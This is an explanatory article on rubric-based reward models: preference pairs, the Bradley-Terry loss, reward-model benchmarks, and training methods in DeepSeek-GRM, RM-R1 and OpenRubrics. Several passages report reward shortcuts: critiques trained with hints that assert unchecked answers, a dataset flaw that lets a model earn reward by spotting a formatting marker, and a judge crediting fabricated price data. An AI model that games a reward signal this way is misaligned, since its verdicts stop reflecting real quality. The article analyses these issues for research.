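# Rubric-based reward models: generated criteria, critique before scoring, and the preference data they need

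## Reward models, preference pairs and scoring against a rubric

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers need one when no program can check the answer, as a unit test can for a sorting function but not for a letter of condolence. In a rubric-based reward model, a language model first writes a list of criteria for the task (the rubric), then critiques each answer against those criteria, and then gives a score or picks the better answer.

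Older reward models learn from large collections of choices between answers, and human choices cost money. A reward model that can state what a good answer requires might need far fewer choices. The main question about this design is whether it does. Answering that requires counting every source of supervision, including any stronger model that writes the training examples.

### What a preference pair records

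*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the main uses of a reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the policy's weights stay fixed. The policy writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter data, keeping the highest-scoring answers as examples for further training.

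The usual raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking which answer is preferred. Take an invented prompt: "Explain why leaves turn yellow in autumn, in no more than 30 words." Answer A runs to 40 words:

Leaves look green in summer because they are full of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures sunlight. As days shorten, the tree stops making chlorophyll and breaks down what is left. Yellow pigments called carotenoids, present all along, then show through.

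Answer B has 22:

> In autumn trees stop making green chlorophyll. As it breaks down, yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer become visible.

Both explanations are right, but A breaks the limit the user set, so the label marks B as preferred. The pair doesn't include that reason, and it usually doesn't include the strength of the preference either. Annotators sometimes grade answers on a scale of 1 to 5, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the common practice is to reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the strength of the preference to the training loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after the gains shrank.

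The number of pairs can also overstate how much independent data a dataset contains. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and Lambert notes that a reward model overfits if its developers shuffle such pairs into the data as though they were independent.

The label in a preference pair can come from a model or a program instead of a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources. Malik and colleagues used two collections of pairs to train their own reward models, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences for one of them, which contains 270,000 pairs. Readers therefore can't infer how many human judgements went into a reward model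 from the number of preference pairs it was trained on.

### From pairs to a number: the Bradley-Terry model

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Give each answer a score r. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

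Suppose a reward model gives the fuller answer A a score of 2 and the shorter answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a predicted chance of about 73% that a judge prefers A and 27% that the judge prefers B. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores so that the labels in the data become probable. For each pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer:

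$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If B is the chosen answer, the scores above give a loss of −log 0.27, about 1.31. The loss would fall to 0.69 if the scores were equal, and to 0.31 if B were ahead by one point. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this loss, averaged over the whole dataset, as logistic regression on score differences.

Some limits follow from the formula. It uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 mean the same as 2 and 1. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so any amount the model adds to every answer to that prompt cancels out. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1.5 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. The formula also gives each answer a single strength and treats every departure from it as noise, so two groups of annotators who consistently want different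 things look much like a single group that chooses inconsistently. The training data also constrain scores only for the kinds of comparison they include. If no training preference depended on a word limit, the loss contains nothing that would push A's score below B's.

### Scalar and generative, pointwise and pairwise

A scalar reward model outputs only a single number. Its developers usually add a small linear layer to a language model to convert its last internal state into a score, then train it with the loss above. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, and a program extracts the score or preference from it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate, semi-scalar kind that outputs both a written critique and a number.

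Besides being readable, a generative model's judgements of the same answer can vary, so its users can sample many of them and combine the results by voting. Repeated sampling doesn't help with a scalar model, which returns the same number each time. Sampling many judgements takes more computation because the generative model has to write out each one in full.

A reward model can score pointwise or pairwise, whatever form its output takes. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score, so it can handle any number of answers. A pairwise model only picks the better of two, so it cannot grade a single answer and needs an extra procedure to rank more than two. The Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs but scores pointwise, so it is easily mistaken for a pairwise model. A pointwise model also need not see each answer in isolation. DeepSeek-GRM, built by Liu, Wang and colleagues, can read all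 the answers together and then give each a whole number from 1 to 10.

The order of the answers can sway a pairwise judge's verdict, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.

### The same two answers under a rubric

Teachers used rubrics long before anyone applied them to language models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, each of which a judge can check independently of the others. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give each dimension of quality a graded score, from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. It treats giving a single overall mark, which education researchers call holistic scoring, as a forerunner of rubrics.

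For the prompt about autumn leaves, a rubric might have three criteria with weights that add up to 1. The judge writes a critique under each criterion and then a score out of 10.

| Criterion | Weight | Critique of A | A | Critique of B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no more than 30 words | 0.4 | 40 words, ten over the limit | 0 | 22 words | 10 |
| Gives the right cause: chlorophyll breaks down and exposes yellow pigment already in the leaf | 0.4 | Correct | 10 | Correct | 10 |
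| Adds detail that helps the reader | 0.2 | Names the pigments, explains the summer green, mentions shorter days | 10 | No reason why trees stop making chlorophyll | 5 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | | 6.0 | | 9.0 |

Someone who read both answers quickly and gave each a single mark for overall quality might well give A an 8 and B a 7, since A is just as accurate and teaches more. But B is the better answer, because A's word count is wrong, a fault the reader would miss without counting.

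*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar, real case in which a scalar reward model scored three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the thought experiment illustrates superposition, scored 4.48. A copy made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. Treated as Bradley-Terry scores, these imply a probability of almost exactly 50% that the correct answer is preferred to the short false one, and about 54% that the longer false answer is preferred to the correct one. The team chose the case to illustrate the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

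The rubric does not guarantee the right result. In the table, B finishes ahead as long as the weight on detail is less than twice the weight on the word limit. If the weights change to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, A wins by 9.0 to 7.5, even though the critiques are unchanged and accurate. A also wins if the rubric omits the first criterion. Much of the judgement about what the user wants is therefore made in writing the rubric, before anyone assesses an answer. A person or a stronger model can write the criteria. Preference pairs can help too, because if B is labelled as preferred, a developer can discard any rubric under which A wins. Several training methods use this check, known as a consistency filter.

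A scalar model might also learn to respect word limits if it were trained on enough pairs where the limit decides the preference, so the example does not prove it incapable of the task. The rubric makes the check explicit for this prompt and leaves a written record that a person can correct.

Developers can have one model do every step, or have a rubric generator write the criteria and pass them to a separate judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the second arrangement as two functions. The rubric generator takes the prompt and returns a rubric, and the judge takes the prompt, the answers and the rubric and returns the best answer. Because this generator never sees the answers, it could write a criterion for the 30-word limit, which is in the prompt, but could not base one on the fact that only one answer mentions shorter days. In other designs, including DeepSeek-GRM,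 the model that writes the criteria reads the answers first.

### Where the design came from

The parts of rubric-based reward models were developed at different times. Liu, Wang and colleagues credit Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, with introducing written principles for language models; people wrote those principles by hand. Reward models that write a critique before they score, such as the Critique-out-Loud models of Ankner and colleagues, appeared in 2024. In 2025, reward models began to generate the criteria as well, with DeepSeek-GRM an early example. Han and colleagues also list an earlier method, published by Cook and colleagues in 2024, in which a model derives a checklist from the user's instruction. The work of writing criteria by hand drove much of the shift to automation. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000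 conversations, nearly ten per conversation.

### The benchmarks and their chance levels

A benchmark for reward models consists of prompts with answers whose correct ranking is already known. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the best answer first. Accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, because 60% is poor when there are two answers to choose from but respectable when there are four.

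| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers to chat, safety and reasoning prompts from earlier datasets | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the one good answer among four, in five of six domains | 25%; the sixth domain, Ties, uses another scoring rule |
| RM-Bench | Score a correct answer above a subtly wrong one, across differences in style | 50% |
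| RMB | Match a language-model judge's preferences on real users' prompts | 50% with two answers, 1/N with N answers and one best |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct one of two answers to a hard question | 25% for a guessing judge that must be right in both orders; 50% for a model that scores each answer alone |
| PPE, human preference | Match the choices of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers | 50% |
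| PPE, correctness | Prefer correct to incorrect answers on five existing tests | 50% on a pair; with N answers, the share of them that are correct |

RewardBench is the oldest and most widely used of these. Liu, Yao and colleagues object that such benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, they had GPT-4o write nearly all of both the better and the worse answers, and used an uncensored model for the harmful ones. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, reports that it has about 1,330 prompts.

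The nine comparisons fall into three groups. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer does. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard, for an average of 50%. Hard accuracy can therefore fall well below chance, and an average near 50% does not necessarily mean that the model is choosing at random.

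RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. Five of its six domains test factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus (whether the answer addresses the question). The instruction-following prompts resemble the one about leaves. Malik and colleagues added a checkable constraint to each prompt and grouped one answer that satisfies it with three that do not. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect answers. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because the domains range from 102 to 495 prompts, an instruction-following prompt counts about three times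 as much as a focus prompt.

Comparisons between scalar and generative models on JudgeBench have to allow for their different chance levels. Tan and colleagues built the benchmark from 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions with checkable answers, 154 of them on general knowledge and the rest on reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. A generative judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts contradict each other. Guessing at random between the two answers therefore scores 25% on average, and always picking the first answer scores zero. Some judges may also declare a tie, and a tie combined with one correct verdict counts as correct, so guessing evenly among the three verdicts succeeds one time in three. A scalar model scores each answer alone, so the order doesn't affect it and its chance level is 50%.

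The benchmarks also use different standards for the right answer. PPE's first part uses human preferences. RMB uses a language model's preferences, which could favour a reward model with similar tendencies. JudgeBench and PPE's second part use answers that can be checked for correctness. The factuality labels in RewardBench 2 come from two language models that had to agree, and the team spot-checked them.

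Even so, the results tend to move together. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. They did not test generative models in that comparison, but if those behave the same way, an improvement on all four benchmarks is much weaker evidence than four independent confirmations.

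## One model that writes criteria, critiques and scores

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published DeepSeek-GRM in April 2025. The model writes its criteria, critiques and scores from 1 to 10 in one stretch of text. Liu and colleagues trained the main version from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using preference labels. These labels can only be used to check the final scores, so the criteria and critiques have to improve some other way.

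### What the model writes

The instructions to DeepSeek-GRM contain four general criteria: whether the answer follows the user's instructions, and how useful, detailed and relevant it is. Each criterion has score bands. For example, an answer that follows every instruction earns 9 or 10, and one that follows none earns 1 or 2. The model then adds its own criteria for each prompt, with percentage weights, while the four general criteria stay the same.

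In one example from Liu and colleagues, a student asks for an expansive exam review of behavioural neuroscience that uses analogies or metaphors to explain the material. DeepSeek-GRM gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the core material, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the answer is. Its critique described both answers as thorough but the metaphors in the second as more creative. It scored them 8 and 9, which agrees with the label.

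In the rubric for the autumn-leaves prompt, the totals were calculated from the weights, but DeepSeek-GRM writes its overall score directly. A program only reads off the final numbers. The weighted criteria influence the score because they come earlier in the same text, though nothing forces the score to follow from them. In another printed example, about a programming problem, the model wrote four weighted criteria for the code and critiqued both answers under them. It then gave sub-scores under the four general criteria (8, 7, 8 and 9) and reported their average, 8, without using the tailored weights.

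In a preliminary test, GPT-4o judged no better with criteria it had written itself, but it did improve with criteria that had passed a consistency filter. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write criteria as part of its output. Their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages.

### Stage one: imitating judgements that reach the right verdict

The training examples for the first stage come from DeepSeek-V2.5, a model with 236 billion parameters. It judges the answers to each prompt three times, writing criteria, critiques and scores each time. A judgement counts as correct only if the best answer scores higher than every other answer, so a tie counts as incorrect. If there is only one answer, its score has to match a known label of right or wrong.

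Liu and colleagues discard the wrong judgements. They also discard any prompt on which all three judgements were correct, because it is too easy to be informative. The 27-billion-parameter model then learns to reproduce the remaining judgements word for word, along with a larger set of ordinary instruction-following examples.

The filter keeps some judgements that are right by chance. Suppose DeepSeek-V2.5 is guessing between two answers. Ignoring ties, three guesses will include both right and wrong ones 75% of the time, so the prompt stays in the data with at least one lucky judgement. On a prompt where the model is right 90% of the time, the three judgements disagree only 27% of the time. Dropping the easy prompts therefore raises the share of cases in which a correct verdict is weak evidence of good criteria.

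To cover prompts too hard for the model to judge correctly in three attempts, Liu and colleagues also used hinted sampling. They told the model which answer was best, asked for one judgement and kept it if the scores agreed with the hint. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, the hint was the preference strength that annotators had recorded.

Critiques in the hinted judgements sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems. Liu and colleagues report this without testing the cause, but the hint itself may explain it. Suppose two answers to a long sum give 4,183 and 4,193. Without the hint, a model has to work out the total to determine which is right. With the hint, it can simply write that the second calculation is correct and give the second answer 9 and the first 4. The filter accepts this judgement because the scores are right. The smaller model then learns to imitate a critique that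 asserts something without checking it, even though it will have no hint when it judges new answers.

The hinted examples still helped overall. After the first stage, average accuracy on four benchmarks (RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE) was 68.8%. It fell to 68.0% without the hinted examples, to 67.4% without the unhinted ones, and to 66.1% without either. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hinted examples may have contributed less because of the shortcuts.

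### Stage two: a reward for the verdict

In the second stage the model writes its own judgements and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to how they turn out. The reward model is now the model in training, and the preference labels supply its reward:

$$
\text{reward} =
\begin{cases}
+1 & \text{if the best answer gets the highest score} \\
-1 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, explain its main advantage. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model, about as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group:

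$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

DeepSeek-GRM's groups contain four judgements. If three are right and one is wrong, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right judgement gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the words of the right judgements more likely and those of the wrong one less likely. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the prompt has no effect, so Liu and colleagues removed prompts that a small DeepSeek model had judged correctly in all three attempts.

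A penalty keeps the model close to its initial version. When the penalty was too small, accuracy collapsed on some kinds of prompt, such as the chat prompts in RewardBench, so the team used the largest of the four values it tried. That value also kept the output in the required format without a separate reward for formatting. The two stages together took about 35 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%. It raised the accuracy of a model trained only on ordinary instruction data, without DeepSeek-V2.5's judgements, from 66.1% to 68.7%. Imitating the larger model's criteria and critiques therefore added 1.2 points to the final accuracy, which suggests that most of that accuracy is available without a teacher's written judgements. Both versions used preference labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the labels are unnecessary.

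### Voting by adding up the scores

To combine several sampled judgements of the same answers, each with its own criteria and critiques, Liu and colleagues add up each answer's scores:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score that judgement j gives to answer i, and k is the number of judgements. Suppose three judgements of two answers are (7, 6), (5, 7) and (8, 6). The totals are 7 + 5 + 8 = 20 and 6 + 7 + 6 = 19, so the first answer wins. It would also win a simple count of verdicts, by two to one. But the sum also takes account of margins. If the judgements were (7, 6), (7, 6) and (4, 9), the first answer would still win the count but lose the sum by 18 to 21.

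Summing also makes the scale finer. A single judgement has ten possible scores, so two good answers often tie. The sum of 32 judgements can take any of 289 values, from 32 to 320. The team shuffles the answers before each judgement so that a bias towards the first position doesn't affect every sample in the same way.

The programming example is a real case of voting. The prompt is to write a JavaScript function that lists a sequence with one rule for even positions and another for odd ones. Answer 2 is correct, while Answer 1 adds an extra term at the odd positions.

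| Judgement | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Rating from the filter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgement is a tie because its critique reports a mistake in both answers, though only Answer 1 contains one. The other two judgements locate the mistake correctly, so the vote still gives the right result.

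The ratings in the last column come from another model, a scalar one also built on Gemma 2, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model. It takes the prompt, the answers and a complete judgement, and outputs a number for how likely the judgement is to be correct. The team trained it on judgements from the first stage and from DeepSeek-GRM itself, each marked right or wrong by comparison with the preference label. Before a vote, the model ranks the judgements and the team discards the lower half. Training this filter also uses the preference data, so any count of what the full system needs should include that use.

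| Judgements per prompt | Voting alone | Voting after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9% | |
| 1, most likely wording | 69.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues report average gains across the four benchmarks of 3.1 points with 32 votes and 4.9 points with the filter added, compared with one randomly sampled judgement. That baseline is low, because a user who wants only one judgement would have the model choose the most likely next word at every step, which already averages 69.9%. Compared with that score, the gains are 1.1 and 2.9 points, and the model must generate 32 times as much text. Most of the improvement comes from the first eight samples.

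The gain from voting is small, so the sampled judgements must share many of their errors, with nearly every sample wrong in the same direction on some prompts. If each judgement had a 67.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of just three would be right about 76% of the time, but 32 votes reach only 71.0%. (The comparison is rough because some RMB prompts have more than two answers.) Rewriting the criteria doesn't help much if the model cannot detect the flaw in an answer.

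Sampling more judgements could not make up for the model not knowing the right answer, most clearly in coding. On the coding pairs in PPE's correctness part, a single judgement was right 50.1% of the time and a vote over 32 judgements was right 49.9%, both no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 86.6% when the prompt included a reference solution.

Filtering judgements helped more than adding votes. Keeping only the top-ranked judgement out of 32 gave an average of 71.5%, slightly more than summing all 32 did. The best number to keep varied by benchmark. On PPE's correctness part, the top judgement alone scored 65.2% and the top 16 scored 63.2%, but on RMB the top judgement scored 65.2% and the top 16 scored 70.3%.

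Voting can also substitute for a bigger model, at least on RewardBench. With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, against 88.4% for a 671-billion-parameter version that judged each prompt once. But the team lacked the computing resources to train the bigger version beyond the first stage, and used fewer sampled judgements in that stage, so the comparison probably understates what a fully trained large model could do.

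### RM-R1: rubrics for chat, solutions for reasoning

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came out a month after DeepSeek-GRM and introduced a family of reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models also write criteria and critiques in one text, but they judge answers in pairs and end with the letter of the better one, so they give no scores to add up.

In RM-R1's chain-of-rubrics format, the model first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. Chat covers open conversation, factual questions, style and safety. For chat prompts, the model writes a rubric with weights, explains why it chose them, compares the answers, quoting or summarizing each, and gives its verdict. Reasoning covers mathematics, code and problems that take several steps of inference. For reasoning prompts, the model solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric, then compares both answers with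 its own solution. Chen and colleagues argue that correctness matters most on these prompts and that general criteria are less useful than an attempt at the answer. DeepSeek-GRM's failure on coding pairs is consistent with that view, although RM-R1's own solution can also be wrong.

RM-R1 is trained in two parts, like DeepSeek-GRM, but with outside models as teachers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgements for nearly 9,000 preference pairs, and about a quarter of them were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. For these, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, the faulty judgement and the correct label, and o3 wrote a corrected version. Roughly a quarter of the teaching examples therefore came from a model that was given the correct label, as in hinted sampling. The team had noticed that Claude did better on easy prompts and paid more attention to safety, while o3 did better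 on hard prompts but put too much weight on helpfulness.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, again with GRPO, using groups of seven judgements. The reward is +1 if the final letter matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An extra reward for correct formatting made no significant difference.

The 32-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 85.8% on RewardBench before this training. Imitating the teachers alone raised it to 89.0%, reinforcement learning alone to 90.8%, and both together to 91.4%. The teachers' text therefore added 0.6 points to reinforcement learning on the labels alone, broadly in line with the 1.2 points in DeepSeek-GRM on a different set of benchmarks. The text may also have made training more stable. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, training without the teachers' examples became unstable near the end and the reward dropped sharply, while training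 that began with them improved smoothly.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the teachers improve the rubrics. In their example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The model trained without teachers gave 40% of the weight to relevance, the rest to coverage and clarity, and none to accuracy. It chose a long list without explanations. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose a shorter list with explanations, which matched the label. The team selected this example, so it is weak evidence for the claim.

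Some RM-R1 models don't use the rubric format and start from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues gave these no teacher judgements and simply told them to compare the answers impartially and end with a letter, without mentioning rubrics or types of prompt. The largest of them averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, the highest average in the paper, against 81.2% for the largest version with the rubric instructions. RM-R1's top result therefore didn't come from generated rubrics, but the gap can't isolate the effect of the rubric because the two versions started from different models.

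### What the preference label trains

During reinforcement learning, both systems compare the label only with the verdict, which is the highest score in DeepSeek-GRM and the final letter in RM-R1. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token of the judgement. If a model writes an irrelevant criterion and a false critique but still chooses the right answer, training makes all three more likely.

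The label can still improve the criteria indirectly. A criterion that helps the model find the better answer will appear more often in judgements with a positive advantage, so it should become more common over many prompts. DeepSeek-GRM provides some evidence of this. When Liu and colleagues gave its criteria to GPT-4o, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about two points on each of two test sets, so the criteria evidently carried information that a different judge could use.

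DeepSeek-GRM's critiques seem weaker than its criteria. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the model's errors on each benchmark and found that the criteria were sound in most cases. The errors usually came from a wrong critique, often because the task required counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge. Sometimes the weights led to the wrong result. In a few cases the person checking the errors disagreed with the benchmark's label.

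One of DeepSeek-GRM's failure cases shows that a model can reach a defensible verdict despite making an unfounded claim in its critique. A user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply are out of date. One answer admits that it has no access to live data and explains where to look. The other supplies a table of "updated" prices. DeepSeek-GRM credited the second answer with accurate prices, which it had no means of checking, but still scored the first higher, 7 to 5. This counts as an error because the label favours the answer with the table, though many people would agree with the model's verdict. A reward based on this label would penalise that verdict without separately correcting the unfounded claim about the prices.

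RM-R1's sickle-cell critique has a similar weakness. It marks down the long list partly for including vision loss, which it describes as atypical. That criticism is at least debatable, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The verdict would still have earned the full reward because it matched the label.

Flaws in the preference data can also teach a model to get the verdict right for reasons unrelated to its rubric. Chen and colleagues found one in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used collection of pairs. In about 30% of the data, the rejected answers always contained a formatting marker that opens a speaker's turn, and the preferred answers never did. A model could have earned +1 on every such pair by looking for the marker, whatever criteria it wrote. The team removed that part of the data, but they could do so only because the pattern was conspicuous, and a subtler one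 could easily remain.

The criteria and critiques are trained directly only in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate accepted judgements word for word. DeepSeek-V2.5, Claude and o3 supply these judgements, and the preference labels determine which are kept or corrected. The number of preference pairs alone therefore understates the supervision that went into either system. That number is already large, with about 64,000 pairs in RM-R1's reinforcement stage and 237,000 examples in DeepSeek-GRM's. Not all of these labels record human choices. Some of the mathematics labels in DeepSeek-GRM's data came from checking answers against known solutions, and the worse answers in one of RM-R1's coding datasets were produced by inserting bugs.

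### Changing the order of work

Later designs keep the generated criteria but divide the work differently. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues built a two-turn reward model called branch-and-rethink. In the first turn, it selects a few dimensions that are critical for the prompt, such as factuality or safety, and suggests what might be wrong. In the second, it deliberately goes over the case again. They are concerned that a model which weighs many qualities at once spreads its attention thinly and analyses none of them well. DeepSeek-GRM's instructions seem open to that objection, since they include four general criteria in every judgement before the tailored ones.

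Liu and colleagues proposed a more thorough separation. They suggested writing and storing the criteria in advance, then having a different model or a program apply them, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Separation would also change what the preference label can train, because a developer could give the rubric to a fixed judge, see whether the judge picks the preferred answer, and reward the rubric based on the result.

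## Separate rubric generators trained from preference pairs

To learn to write rubrics, a model needs good rubrics to imitate, or at least some signal that one rubric is better than another. Developers can create example rubrics from preference pairs by showing a large language model both answers, telling it which one was preferred, and asking it to propose criteria that would explain the preference. They can then train a smaller rubric generator on those criteria.

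### From a label to a list of criteria

In the pair about autumn leaves, the label favours B, the 22-word answer, over A, the 40-word answer. A model that sees the label could explain it by saying that B keeps to the 30-word limit, that B is shorter, or that B avoids technical terms such as "carotenoids". This one label is consistent with all three explanations. The model will probably give the word limit, because the prompt states it and the model has already learned that users mind when an answer ignores an explicit instruction.

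Choosing one of two answers conveys at most one bit of information, while a rubric with eight criteria may be a hundred words long. Almost everything in the rubric therefore comes from the prompt, the answers and the knowledge of the model that writes it, which is a reason to think a few thousand pairs might be enough to train a generator.

Comparing two answers cannot reveal a fault they share. If A and B gave the same wrong cause for the yellow colour, they would not differ in accuracy, so a rubric built only from their differences would leave accuracy out.

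### Contrastive generation in OpenRubrics

OpenRubrics, first released in October 2025, is a large collection of prompts with generated rubrics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, had GPT-4.1-Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write them. For each pair the model received the prompt and both answers, marked as chosen and rejected, with instructions to work in three steps:

1. List every explicit requirement in the prompt. These become hard rules.
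2. Note the concrete reasons why the chosen answer is better.
3. Turn each reason into a criterion that would apply to any topic. These become principles.

One example of a concrete reason in the instructions is that the chosen answer correctly said that Zeus is a myth. The final rubric must not mention Zeus, so the reason would have to be reworded as something like "The response states facts accurately."

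For the leaf prompt, the word limit would be a hard rule. The second criterion in the earlier table, that chlorophyll breaks down and exposes yellow pigment, would be too specific for a principle and would become "explains the cause correctly". General principles are easier to predict from a prompt, but they leave the judge to check more of the facts without help from the rubric.

Some datasets include grades for more than two answers per prompt. For these, GPT-4.1-Mini receives all the answers, ordered from best to worst, and looks for differences between adjacent answers and between the top answers and the rest.

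Many of the preference labels in OpenRubrics did not come from people, although Liu, Xu and colleagues call them human preferences. In UltraFeedback, one of the source datasets, a language model scored the answers, and the team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For a set of instruction-following prompts, programs checked whether each answer met the constraints. For the science and medical prompts, the team generated answers with several open models and used two existing reward models to choose the best and the worst. Those reward models were themselves trained on preference data, and counting only OpenRubrics' own pairs would leave that data out.

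### The consistency filter

A generated rubric can sound sensible and still favour the wrong answer, so the team tests each one. A judge receives the prompt, the answers and the rubric, but not the label, and picks the better answer. It first names one objective "gatekeeper" criterion, such as a word limit. It then assesses each answer under every criterion and declares a winner. The rubric passes if

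$$
\frac{\text{pairs on which the judge agrees with the label}}{\text{all pairs of answers to the prompt}} \geq 0.5
$$

Two answers make only one pair, so the rubric passes only if the judge gets that pair right. Four graded answers make six pairs, and the rubric passes if the judge gets three of them right. Only the pairs the judge got right enter the training data. In the main description, one model writes and checks the rubrics, but the table of settings lists Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge. Using a different judge makes the test a little stricter, because a model that did not write the rubric has to be able to use it.

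The filter removes rubrics that contradict the label, but it is a weak test of rubric quality. A judge that guessed at random would pass half of all rubrics written for single pairs, and about 66% of those written for six pairs. On easy pairs, a competent judge can pass a bad rubric because it would choose the right answer anyway. If answer A had said that leaves turn yellow because frost paints them, the judge would prefer B under almost any rubric, including one about tone. The filter doesn't test whether the judge would have been right without the rubric. All the explanations of the leaf label would also pass, since the word limit, brevity and plain vocabulary all favour B.

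The filter can also reject good rubrics. If the judge miscounts the words in A, it may choose A, and the team would then discard a rubric that correctly included the limit. Wrong labels do more systematic damage. If an annotator overlooked the limit and preferred A for its detail, a rubric with the limit would lead the judge to choose B, so the filter would reject that rubric and keep one that rewarded depth. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may still reflect biases in the datasets and models, particularly on subjective or culturally sensitive questions.

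### Learning to write the rubric from the prompt alone

The surviving rubrics serve as training data for two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One becomes the generator and learns to reproduce each rubric word by word:

$$
\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p(R_t \mid x, R_{<t})
$$

Here x is the prompt, $R_t$ is the next token of the rubric and $R_{<t}$ is the rubric so far. The formula does not include the answers, so the small generator has to predict from the prompt alone which criteria are likely to matter, whereas GPT-4.1-Mini could use the flaws in the rejected answer. The other copy is trained as the judge, which writes the critique and verdict given the prompt, both answers and the rubric. Liu, Xu and colleagues call the pair of models Rubric-RM.

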